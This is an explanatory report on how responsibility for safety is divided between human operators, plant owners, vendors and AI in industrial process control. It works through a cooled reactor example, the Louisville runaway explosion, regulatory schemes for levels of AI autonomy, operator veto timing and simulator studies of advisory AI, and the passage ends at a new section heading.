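# Shared responsibility between human operators and AI in industrial control: from advice to predictive and adaptive control

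## How an industrial plant is controlled and where AI enters

Industrial process control keeps a physical process, such as a chemical reaction, a boiler or a fermentation, at conditions that yield a good product without hurting anyone. Instruments measure the process, controllers adjust it, and people supervise both. Most of the routine adjusting has been automatic for decades. Software that learns from plant data came later. A company can use it to advise the operator, let it adjust the equipment directly, or let it keep revising its own calculations while the plant runs. Who can stop a wrong action, and who can fairly be held responsible for it, depends on how the software is used.

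The operator is the person who supervises the process from the control desk. The plant owner is the company that runs the plant and holds its licence or legal duties. Regulations often use "operator" for the company, which makes arguments about blame harder to follow.

### A cooled reactor

Take a closed steel tank with a stirrer. The operator fills it with ingredients, they react, and the reaction gives off heat. Cold water running through coils inside the tank carries the heat away. The temperature T of the contents follows from a simple balance:

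M·c·dT/dt = Q(T) − U·A·(T − Tw)

M and c are the mass of the contents and their heat capacity, Q is the heat the reaction releases each second, A is the area of the coils, Tw is the temperature of the water, and U measures how readily heat passes through the coil wall. Heat removal rises in proportion to the temperature difference between the contents and the water, but heat release rises roughly exponentially with the temperature of the contents (a common rule of thumb is that reaction rates double every 10 °C). Above some temperature, the reaction releases heat faster than the coils can remove it, so the contents get hotter and the reaction speeds up further. Chemists call this thermal runaway, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre names failure of the cooling system as its most frequent cause.

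Suppose the recipe calls for 80 °C, an alarm sounds at 88, an automatic shutdown starts at 95, and the contents start to decompose at 120. The figures are invented, but their order is typical.

### The layers of control

Sensors and valves, such as a thermometer in a tank, a pressure gauge and a motorised valve on the cooling water, form the lowest level of a plant's control system. A controller joins them into a loop, as the US standards institute NIST describes in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment). The thermometer sends its reading to the controller, which compares it with a target, called the setpoint, and uses an algorithm to turn the difference into a new valve position. The cooling valve opens a little further when the tank is above the setpoint, at 82 °C for example, and closes a little when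 the tank is below it, at 79 °C.

This feedback loop is closed, meaning the controller's output reaches the valve without anyone's approval. People stopped adjusting that valve by hand long ago, so AI at this layer usually replaces a simple algorithm whose behaviour engineers know well.

A supervisory controller above the loop chooses the setpoints. It might set 80 °C for the first two hours of a batch and 74 °C for the last, or lower the target when the cooling water is warm. In a large plant, one supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects their data. Both levels run continuously, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST.

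The next layer is the operator, who has screens, trend charts and alarms. The operator can change a setpoint, retune a controller or switch the loop to manual and move the valve by hand. NIST's guide states that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but also that people may be unable to meet the timing some processes require, which is why the automatic controllers are there.

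If the temperature climbs anyway, a safety instrumented system (SIS) takes over. It consists of sensors, a logic unit and final elements such as shut-off valves. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. In the example, it would stop the feed and open the cooling fully at 95 °C. An SIS is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. In older installations, the two systems were not connected. In some newer ones, they exchange data or share a single device from one vendor, but these installations must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511.

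The last safeguard is physical relief. At a set pressure, a rupture disc bursts or a spring-loaded valve lifts and lets gas out, without any software. The device's weak point is its size, which a designer sets years earlier based on an assumed worst-case reaction in the tank.

A reactor of this kind, used to make caramel colouring, exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, on November 12, 2024, and killed two people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reconstructs how its layers failed. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, regulated temperature with steam or cooling water in the coils, and pressure with a vent valve. At 2:39 p.m. the vent valve closed without a command. A minute later the PLC commanded it to open fully, but it stayed shut. Steam kept heating the batch toward its setpoint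 of 300 °F (149 °C). When the batch passed the setpoint at 2:47, the PLC shut off the steam and turned on the cooling water, but the temperature kept rising. Operators had noticed the problem, and at 2:53 a technician tried to turn the valve with a wrench. The relief system opened at 2:54, and the pressure dipped, then climbed again. The vessel, rated for 75 psi, burst at 2:57 after a last recorded peak of 237 psi.

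The cooling came on and the relief system opened, but neither was large enough. Nobody at the site knew that the sugar could decompose so violently, and the Board estimated that the relief system needed to be four times larger. The plant recorded no data on the vent valve's actual position, so investigators had to infer it from camera footage and from readings elsewhere in the exhaust system. A program controlling the reactor from the plant's data alone would have had a command to open and a rising pressure, but no direct evidence that the valve was stuck.

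Eighteen minutes passed between the valve fault and the explosion. At T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, the operator called for help with a cooling problem ten minutes before the burst, according to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute. The likely cause was an inadequate cooling system. The time between a fault and the hazardous event if nothing intervenes, which engineers call the process safety time, limits what an operator can be expected to do.

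### Where AI sits

The usual map of a plant's computers is the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from field instruments at Level 0 to business systems at Levels 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, its own included, gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level. Set beside the reactor, they look like this:

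| Purdue level | In the reactor example | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Thermometer, pressure gauge, water valve | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC that holds 80 °C | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads, maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory controller, operator's screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, alerts to the operator |
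| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant data archive, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company offices | Workflow, analysis of plant and business data, language models and agents |

The agencies define AI broadly enough to include ordinary PLC code and even some safety instrumented systems, as AI without machine learning. Their advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, which raise the new questions. They expect predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5. They write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for plant equipment.

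Most entries in the table involve monitoring or advice. Load balancing and maintaining a safe state, both at Level 1, come closest to control. Elsewhere in the document, CISA tells plant owners to expect vendors to sell devices with AI features for modifying control. Drug makers already had a similar case. The National Academies' *Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing on the Horizon* (2021) gives the example of a statistical model that uses light scattered by a cell culture to control the glucose and lactate in the tank.

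The level also does not show what an approver most needs to know, which is whether the program only suggests a setting or changes it directly. A program at Level 3 may display a suggested temperature on a screen or write it into the supervisory controller. The map also has no separate row for the safety instrumented system and the relief valve, although an AI that could alter their limits would be a different proposal from one that can only move the cooling valve.

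### Three control roles

What the AI may do is its control role, and the reactor shows three of them.

An advisory AI recommends actions to the operator. For example, it might forecast that the batch will reach 86 °C in ten minutes and suggest opening the water valve from 40 to 55 percent. The suggestion takes effect only if the operator carries it out or approves it. A bad suggestion can still do harm, but in principle a person reviews it before the valve moves.

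If the same AI has closed-loop control, it opens the valve itself or changes the temperature controller's setpoint. It may use model predictive control, which forecasts the process and repeatedly calculates the best moves within stated limits. The operator can watch the AI and switch it off, but by then the water flow has already changed. The remaining protection comes from limits on the AI's output, the operator's speed of response, and the SIS and relief system.

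With adaptive control, the AI also revises its model of the reactor as data come in. When scale builds up on the coils, U in the heat balance falls, and a fixed model would overestimate the cooling. An adaptive controller lowers its estimate of U and opens the valve sooner. But if the coils are clean and the thermometer starts to read low, the contents appear cooler than the model predicted, so the AI raises its estimate of U and supplies less water to a tank that is hotter than the reading shows. These revisions also mean that the controller in use differs somewhat from the one the engineers tested.

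CISA and its partners make much the same distinctions in their voluntary guidance. For passive systems, they recommend sending the AI's suggestions through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". For AI that updates control logic, they ask for safety thresholds, alternative sensors or other points at which a person steps in.

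### Four meanings of responsibility

The same agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". "Humans" could refer to the operator, the control engineer, the vendor's programmer or the plant manager, and "responsible" also has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate senses of the word that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart first distinguished. Four of them matter most in a control room.

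The plainest kind of responsibility is having a task, as when the PLC has to hold 80 °C and the operator has to respond to alarms. Porter and colleagues add that a sound assignment should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The evacuation task at Louisville failed at least the third of these criteria. Site procedures required people to evacuate once the reactor passed its safe operating limits, but according to the Board, the company had not adequately trained them on those limits and had installed no alarm to signal when the reactor passed them.

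What caused an outcome is a question of fact, and several actors or events can be causes at once. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Both the stuck vent valve and the undersized relief system meet this test. With a relief system of the right size, the valve fault would only have spoiled a batch.

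An actor owes an account when others may fairly demand an explanation from them and blame them if it is a poor one. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, this is one half of moral responsibility, and the other half is whether the outcome was truly that actor's doing. Legal liability, by contrast, means that a court or regulator can impose compensation or punishment. It need not follow causation closely, because the law can hold one party vicariously responsible for what another did, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?*. In the Louisville case, American law separates the inquiry into cause from the inquiry into liability, since by statute no one may use the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a suit for damages.

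Only the first two meanings of responsibility apply to an AI: it can have the task of setting the water flow, and it can be a cause of an explosion. Porter and colleagues hold that no AI can bear a moral or legal duty, because no legal system treats one as a person and because an AI cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Philosophers may dispute the second reason, but either way, accountability and liability stay with people and companies when a task moves from the operator to the AI, and they can easily fall on whoever was nearest. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who is blamed for outputs that he or she neither produced nor had the means to understand.

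### Regulatory evidence

A regulator may require a plant owner to prove, before a hazardous process starts and for as long as it runs, that its risks have been considered. Regulatory evidence consists of the tests, analyses and records that the owner must hold or submit as proof. In many safety-critical industries, the owner or manufacturer gathers this evidence into a safety assurance case, an argument with supporting documents that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. According to Ryan and colleagues, preparing the case forces someone to name the hazards and who deals with each before an accident, and lawyers read it if one occurs.

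One federal rule requires American plants that hold listed chemicals above set quantities to conduct a documented hazard review and update it at least every five years. They must also conduct a new review whenever there is a major change to the process, and the owner must resolve any problems identified in that review before starting the changed process.

The Louisville explosion shows what such records are for. In 2012 the company heated the ingredients of one product in a sealed container and recorded a steep rise in temperature and pressure. It enlarged the relief valve openings on the two reactors that made that product from about 4.2 to 10.3 square inches. Nine years later it installed the reactor that exploded. It copied the relief design from an older reactor with the small valve, although it had no record of the reasoning behind that design, and did not use the 2012 test results,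 which it still had.

By then the federal rules no longer covered the site, because it had cut its ammonia stock below the threshold in 2007. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argues that coverage should have led to a properly sized relief system and so prevented the explosion. That is plausible, but in 2003, when the site was covered, it had not done the required hazard reviews, and a worker died when another vessel burst. A duty to hold evidence therefore helps only if someone produces the evidence and someone else checks it.

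An AI in the control loop adds to the plant's documentation. CISA recommends testing the AI away from the live plant first, stating thresholds for falling back to non-AI control, and logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from any human user's. In a plant where the operator and the AI can both move the cooling valve, that log may be the only way to establish afterwards which of them did.

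## Finding out how much control the AI has

A name such as "decision support", "optimiser" or "human in the loop" does not show what a program can do to a valve. "Human in the loop" is the least specific of these, and in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort the arrangements it covers by how far a person's answer can change the result. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it, as when a route planner shows a driver a single route to accept or reject. In an endpoint action, the machine does its part and leaves one real choice to the person, as when the planner offers several routes. In an involved interaction, the two pass the work back and forth, as when the planner and driver plan the trip together from the start. Chiodo and colleagues add that it is hard to prove that a human role is not just a facade.

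By this definition, an AI that shows the reactor's operator a single valve position with yes and no buttons leaves the operator with trivial monitoring. Saying no also achieves less in a reactor than in a computation, because a program stops but the batch keeps releasing heat with the cooling valve where it was.

An approver therefore has to look at what the installation can do as configured. Three published schemes help, one from human factors research and two from nuclear regulators.

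### The three schemes

Researchers first ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. The computer offers no help at the lowest level and decides everything without human input at the highest. The middle levels matter most to a person who approves the computer's actions. Depending on the level, the computer suggests one action, carries it out if the person approves, carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time, or carries it out and then informs the person.

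*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four types: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each type has its own level of automation, because a single scale cannot describe a system that analyses information automatically but leaves every action to a person. For example, an AI that forecasts 86 °C and suggests a valve position scores high on analysis, fairly high on choosing an action and zero on carrying it out.

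*A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) builds on this model and names four settings for the carrying-out stage. Under "manual", the operator carries out the action. Under "consent", the system acts after the operator explicitly approves. Under "exception", the system announces an action and takes it unless the operator rejects it within a set time. Under "autonomous", the system acts, and the operator can only intervene.

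Models of this kind describe a design but predict behaviour poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher's criticism that these models may not match what operators do in complex systems. An approver can use them to find out who can act, but not to predict whether that person will act.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to be ready for licence applications that involve AI. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which it issued in May 2023 as NUREG-2261, has a level 0 for plants without AI and four levels above it:

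- Level 1, insight: the AI optimises work or gives guidance in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control.
- Level 2, collaboration: the AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets the recommendations and carries them out.
- Level 3, operation: the AI decides and acts under human oversight.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: the AI handles operation, control and "intelligent adaptation" without relying on human intervention or oversight.

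The NRC calls these levels notional, and its NUREG reports have no legal force. It published a newer AI plan in September 2025. The 2023 levels are still useful, but they fit a process plant badly in places. The step from level 1 to level 2 changes the possible consequences more than the AI's autonomy, since a person decides in both cases. An AI that moves the valve only after the operator clicks "approve" falls between levels 2 and 3. Adaptation appears only at level 4, so an adaptive controller with an operator watching it has no clear place.

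*AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration*, a set of workshop slides by Dennis (2023), who co-wrote the plan, uses separate scales for safety significance, autonomy and the model's lifecycle, which the levels combine. The lifecycle scale runs from a frozen model to one that updates continuously.

A year later, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) plotted AI autonomy and the significance of a failure on separate axes, producing four regions. A failure has little or no effect on safety or security in regions one and two, but could have a significant effect in regions three and four. Autonomy is lower in regions one and three, where the AI informs a person's decision, and higher in regions two and four, where the AI decides and a person supervises or takes no part. The document is explicitly neither a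 requirement nor guidance, and its chart does not quantify risk.

Regions three and four differ in whether anyone can verify the AI's output before it takes effect. An AI that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system belongs in region three. A hidden error could be grave, but there is time to look for it, so the regulators ask for a robust verification process. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms belong in region four, because a person might technically be able to check their output, but not within a reasonable time. The three regulators say that in this region either the AI has to work properly or a more robust component has to contain its failure, neither of which relies on the operator.

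The regulators also distinguish autonomy from automation. They use "autonomy" only for responses that nobody programmed in advance, so a protection system that trips at a fixed limit counts as automation. The reactor's shutdown at 95 °C is therefore fully automatic but not autonomous. Engineers can say beforehand exactly when it will act and what it will do, which they cannot do for most learned controllers.

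The table applies the schemes to the cooling valve, on the assumption that a badly wrong valve position could start a runaway.

| Arrangement | Choi and Kim's setting | NRC level (2023) | Region (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests 55 percent, operator moves the valve | Manual | 2 | Three |
| AI moves the valve once the operator approves | Consent | Between 2 and 3 | Three |
| AI moves the valve unless the operator objects in time | Exception | 3 | Three if the operator can check in time, otherwise four |
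| AI moves the valve at once, operator watches | Autonomous | 3 | Four |
| The same, and the AI revises its own model | Autonomous | 3 or 4 | Four |

Researchers disagree about which step down this table matters most. Choi and Kim choose the step to consent, because the system then gains the power to act and the operator goes from controlling to approving. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), writing about critical infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, see the crucial distinction as the one between approving an action beforehand and having the power to override it. Both steps matter because connecting the system to the valve allows a software fault or a wrong setting to move equipment, and dropping the approval removes a check. An approver should ask about each step separately.

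### Questions to ask of an installation

Five questions, in this order, cover what the schemes distinguish:

1. Can the AI write to equipment?
2. What happens if the operator does nothing?
3. Can the operator check the output from independent information?
4. Is there time to stop it?
5. Can its parameters change?

To find out whether the AI can write to equipment, an engineer follows its output to the last device that uses it and checks the access rights along the way. The AI can also affect equipment indirectly. For example, a model may estimate the temperature at the centre of the tank from readings at the wall, and the PLC that runs the temperature loop may use that estimate as its measurement. The model never commands a valve, but if its estimate is five degrees low, the PLC supplies too little cooling without anyone's approval. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the model automates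 only the handling of information, even though it is part of a closed loop.

If the AI can write to the control system, the next step is to establish its control authority, meaning which equipment it can move, how far and how fast. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using conventional systems to limit an AI's outputs, so that trust can rest on the surrounding architecture rather than the AI. A simple limiter could confine the AI to valve positions between 35 and 60 percent. The owner would then have to show that every position in that range is safe at every stage of the batch. For example, 35 percent may be ample at the end of a reaction but far too little at its peak.

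An AI with no write access to any system may still affect safety. The three regulators give the example of a program that analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and identifies maintenance tasks to cut. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system would then have to act more often than its designers intended.

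The question about inaction should have one of three answers: nothing moves, the AI moves the equipment after a delay, or the AI has already moved it. Naming a level of automation is not enough, because two plants could use the same name in their safety files and mean opposite things. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) defines "operation by exception" as automation that performs all tasks until it meets specified circumstances, in which operators must approve critical decisions. Choi and Kim use "exception" for a system that acts unless someone objects. If the operator stays silent at a critical moment, the system O'Hara and colleagues describe waits for approval, while Choi and Kim's goes ahead.

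Whether the operator can check the AI's output depends on the instruments as much as on the operator. If the AI recommends less cooling because the tank's thermometer reads too low, an operator who looks at the same thermometer will see nothing wrong. The operator needs a second source, such as another thermometer or the temperature of the cooling water as it leaves the coils. If the water averages 20 °C, the temperature difference that drives heat into the coils is 60 degrees when the tank's contents are at 80 °C and 70 degrees when they are at 90 °C. So if the thermometer reads 80 °C but the contents are at 90 °C, the water carries away about a sixth more heat than it would at 80 °C and comes out warmer, though scale on the coils would hide part of this. The cooling-water check works only if the plant measures the outlet temperature and shows it at the control desk.

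The three regulators note that operators in nuclear plants can memorise the logic of their circuits and compare one instrument with another, whereas many AI systems give the user little information about how they reached an output.

Designing the advice differently may help somewhat. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of an electricity transmission company. It presents evidence for and against several options, whereas other tools give one recommendation to accept or reject. This leaves the operator a real choice and is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. But if all the options rest on the same false reading, comparing them will not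 reveal the error.

### Is there time to stop it?

A veto protects the plant only if the operator can use it before the hazardous event. The test is a sum:

time to alarm + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the process to respond < process safety time

Suppose the AI controls the cooling valve directly, and someone has loaded the settings for a milder recipe, so the AI closes the valve too far. The figures here are illustrative. The temperature reaches the 88 °C alarm threshold after 3 minutes. The operator needs another 3 minutes to work out that the cause is the valve position rather than a failing pump or a bad thermometer. Switching the AI off and opening the valve takes 1 minute, and the contents take 2 more to respond, for a total of 9 minutes. If the process safety time is 8 minutes, the contents start to decompose a minute before the operator's action takes effect, so the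 operator has a formal veto but can't use it in time.

The automatic shutdown at 95 °C may well save the tank, with the relief system as a backup. But the protection then comes from those two systems, and an owner who also counts the operator's veto as a safeguard is mistaken.

These times are not especially pessimistic. In Louisville, a technician tried to turn the vent valve with a wrench fourteen minutes after it closed. Two minutes is also a short time for the process to respond. According to a text from the National Academies Press, industrial processes can take many minutes or even hours to complete most of their response to a control action.

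The sum also shows how to give the operator enough time to use the veto. An alarm triggered by the valve's unusual movement could sound after 1 minute instead of 3, which would cut the total from 9 minutes to 7. That leaves a margin of one minute, which an operator who is also looking after a second batch could easily use up, so the owner should enter slow response times, not average ones. The owner could also limit how fast the AI can close the valve. If that extended the process safety time from 8 minutes to 12, the original 9-minute total would fit.

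Having the AI announce every move removes the 3 minutes to the alarm from the total only if the operator investigates each announcement as a possible fault. Diagnosis, action and response then take 6 minutes, which is less than 8. But if the AI adjusts the valve once a minute and each check takes 3 minutes, a single operator falls behind immediately. After some hours of correct moves, most people would lose track of what the controller is doing and wait for the alarm, which brings the total back to 9 minutes.

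Sharma and Pursiainen infer from a recent ISO specification on controllability that higher autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time. The process safety time quantifies "in time" and also affects how fair it is to blame the operator afterwards. Chiodo and colleagues class insufficient reaction time as a failure of the process and workflow, separate from human failings such as fatigue or overload.

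### Changes to the model and changes around it

The last question is whether the AI's parameters can change. The other answers don't settle this, because an AI that only advises might retrain itself every night, and a closed-loop controller might run for years on a frozen model. The approver needs to know who or what can start an update, and whether the new version can take effect without review. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that when a system adapts, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete.

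However, an AI's control role can change even when its model is frozen. For example, an AI might recommend valve movements and carry out each one only if the operator approves it within five minutes. The operators complain that good recommendations lapse when they are busy, so an engineer changes one setting. Now the AI carries out each recommendation after five minutes unless the operator has rejected it. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result as before, even though the AI has gone from advising the operator to controlling the valve subject to the operator's veto.

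The veto works at first. With the same illustrative times, the operator needs 3 minutes to diagnose a bad recommendation and 1 minute to reject it, so a five-minute timeout leaves a minute to spare. If someone later cuts the timeout to two minutes, the operator can't reject the recommendation until two minutes after the valve has moved. At zero, the AI is in closed loop. Each step changes only one entry in a settings file, because the AI already has a connection to the valve for approved moves. If the operator had been moving the valve by hand, someone would first have had to install that connection. This is why the question of whether the AI can write to equipment comes before the question of what happens when the operator does nothing.

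An approval procedure that covers only changes to the model or the software version would miss changes such as a new default or a shorter timeout. The NRC's review plan for nuclear licences uses a better trigger, calling for a human factors review when a modification affects people's role, tasks, sequence of actions, timing or workload, and is potentially significant to safety. A new default changes the operator's role, and a shorter timeout changes the timing.

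Some systems also switch roles in normal use. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerised procedure that usually runs a series of steps by consent, but operators can choose to control each step themselves. In what the NRC calls adaptive automation, which is different from adaptive control, conditions such as poor task performance or high workload change the degree of automation in real time. On the reactor, this could move the AI from consent to exception just as alarms were multiplying, when the operator would have the least time to object.

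Choi and Kim, by contrast, favour less automation in emergencies, so that the operator keeps authority over rapid, high-stakes decisions. This is partly because the small nuclear reactors they discuss can stay safe for long periods without anyone acting (72 hours in one design). The batch reactor in the example has eight minutes, so their advice does not apply easily to it, and an automatic shutdown has to do what the operator cannot do in that time.

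If an installation can switch roles, the approver should classify it by the most permissive setting that anyone on site, or the software itself, can select. The record should include who can change the default and the timeout, and the shortest timeout at which the operator can still reject a move before it happens. For this reactor, that is four minutes.

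## Dividing responsibility when the AI only advises

Suppose an approver has confirmed that the reactor's AI can only advise. The operator formally makes every decision, but each recommendation depends on a thermometer, a model, a data connection and a screen. Other people chose, built and maintain all of these, so most of those who could have prevented a wrong recommendation are outside the control room.

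### One recommendation, from thermometer to valve

In the earlier example, the AI recommends opening the cooling valve from 40 to 55 percent, based on a forecast from the tank temperature, water flow and valve position. A developer trained the model, and an integrator connected it to the plant's data and screens. The plant owner bought the system, maintains the instruments and writes the procedures. The operator reads the recommendation and decides whether to act on it.

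CISA and its partners tell plant owners to agree these roles with the AI's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator, but they leave most of the division to the parties. A workable rule is to give each duty to whoever can detect the fault in question and correct it. For the reactor, that gives roughly this:

| Point in the chain | What can go wrong | Who owes what |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The thermometer reads three degrees low | Plant owner: calibrate and repair the instruments. Developer: state which readings the model needs and what it does when one is missing or out of date |
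| Forecast | The batch follows a recipe that was not in the training data | Developer: state the conditions in which tests have shown the model to work, and its error rates there. Plant owner: switch the advice off in other conditions |
| Display | The screen shows a five-minute-old recommendation as current | Integrator: connect the right readings, put a time on each recommendation and mark suspect data |
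| Decision | The operator accepts bad advice without checking it | Plant owner: provide the means, training and time for a check. Operator: make the check, and refuse or call for help if it fails |
| Follow-up | The same bad recommendation appears next week | Operator: report it. Plant owner: keep the record and inform the developer. Developer: warn every plant that uses the model |

The conditions in the second row are the AI's operating envelope, the range in which a plant owner can reasonably rely on it. An operator can't be expected to know the envelope's limits unless the developer has stated them and the integrator has put them on the screen.

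The developer's last duty is disclosure, which is easy to leave out of a contract. CISA and its partners want vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, in addition to the usual notices about security flaws. A plant that sees an error once a year may dismiss it as a fluke, but a vendor with fifty such plants would hear of it about once a week if the plants reported it.

### What makes acceptance a decision

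In the fourth row, the operator has a duty to check, and the plant owner has to make that check possible. The operator needs independent measurements, knowledge of the advice's limits, enough time, and freedom to reject the advice without penalty.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ask what a person is responsible for when all the information about an event comes through the system giving the advice. Such an operator cannot tell when a thermometer is wrong. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is invalid. The second part of that training matters as much as the first, because an operator who distrusts "55 percent" must still deal with a warming batch. The procedure should therefore specify a default valve position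 or a person to call.

Error rates are of little use to the operator without the number of real faults, and the agencies ask owners to compare the two. Suppose the cooling fails in 10 out of 1,000 batches and the AI warns of 9 of these failures, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as 90 percent detection. If the AI also warns in 45 of the 990 healthy batches, the operator sees 54 warnings, of which only one in six is real. An operator who knows this will check each warning, but one who has heard only the 90 percent figure may trust the first few too much and, after several false ones, ignore the rest.

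The AI can also indicate when its advice is weak. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for power-grid operators that would alert them in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. Explanations may help too, but CISA and its partners call it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for industrial plants. If a thermometer reads lower than the true temperature, the AI can give a coherent explanation for recommending too little cooling.

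Early advice can give the operator more time. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, writes that a Honeywell assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery predicted potential alarms up to ten minutes ahead. This is the vendor's own claim, reported without the share of predictions that proved right. Ten minutes would be enough to check one recommendation on the reactor, but the operator would still fall behind if recommendations came often. The plant owner has to limit the number of recommendations or say which ones need a full check.

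An operator's freedom to refuse advice depends on how much effort and scrutiny refusing involves. If accepting takes one click, but refusing requires a typed reason and an explanation at the next morning's meeting, a tired operator will accept. Setting a target acceptance rate or investigating only refusals has the same effect. A plant owner can remove most of this pressure by making both answers equally easy and reviewing a sample of each. CISA and its partners advise owners to secure the right to disable AI features, but the operator at the desk also needs a way to turn off bad advice.

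### The formaldehyde experiments

Several European researchers have tested advisory AI on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In the largest of these experiments, *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 participants, mainly chemical engineering master's students, with a mean age of 25. They split them into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 participants. One group used the ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. A second used paper procedures and a system that filtered out less critical alarms. A third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both of these and an AI that detected the fault early, described its consequences and listed the recovery steps.

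Each participant faced three faults. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling fault put the reactor at risk of overheating while alarms filled the screen, and the participant had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field made the repair.

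In the two simpler scenarios, participants with AI reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms than those who had the same tools without AI. In the nitrogen-supply scenario, they also set the pump closer to the recommended value and had less serious outcomes. In the alarm flood, they acknowledged more alarms, but no other measure differed significantly. Task failure rates did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario.

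Filtering the alarms did seem to reduce failures during the flood. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. This is weak evidence because Amazu and colleagues ran about thirty tests for each pair of groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Still, if a plant owner wants AI mainly to help operators through alarm floods, this experiment better supports sorting out the alarms first.

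Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared 23 volunteers without the AI and 25 with it, on the same simulator and the same three faults. During each scenario, they asked participants about the plant's present state and where it was heading. The group with AI did significantly worse on these questions overall. Participants also rated their own awareness of the situation after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had lost track of the process apparently didn't notice, so asking operators whether they still feel in control is a poor safeguard.

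Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants with the AI relied on it too much, while those who worked through the ordinary procedures learned more about the situation. They conclude that AI advice is best used when there is too little time for the procedures. Their results give this conclusion limited support, since the AI brought no significant improvement in the overheating scenario, the hardest of the three. They also report a lower workload with AI, but the overall workload score was about the same in both groups, and only frustration was clearly lower.

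The two papers are probably not independent. Both compare the speed of 21 people with AI and 21 without, on the same simulator with the same faults, so much of the data may come from the same participants. Nearly all the participants were students, who may trust advice more than experienced operators would, or may have more to gain from it.

### Automation bias and missed errors

Automation bias can lead an operator to follow bad advice or to overlook a fault because the AI gave no warning. The formaldehyde experiments did not measure either error. In all three scenarios the fault was in the plant rather than in the advice, and none of the twelve measures Amazu and colleagues took recorded whether participants followed the AI's recommendations. The lower awareness scores make automation bias plausible, but they don't show how many participants would have accepted a wrong valve position.

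In the nitrogen-supply scenario that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe, the AI first attributes the low flow to a failed control valve. Ten seconds later, with the flow still low, it changes its diagnosis to a failed main supply and recommends switching to the backup. An operator who acts within those ten seconds acts on the wrong diagnosis, so the display should mark an early diagnosis like this as provisional.

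*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which also reports work on this simulator, describes a suggestion box that gives the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds. The operator gains time, but must judge the diagnosis while most of the plant still looks normal and there may be nothing to compare it with.

A direct test would give participants mostly sound advice and then, without warning, a recommendation based on a false reading. The researchers would count how many people followed it and how many noticed a fault that the AI had missed. They would also need a comparison group without AI, because some people would misread the same instruments unaided. Without such a test on a given system and its own operators, a plant owner has little basis for claiming that the operator will catch, say, nine out of ten bad recommendations.

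### Advice from a language model

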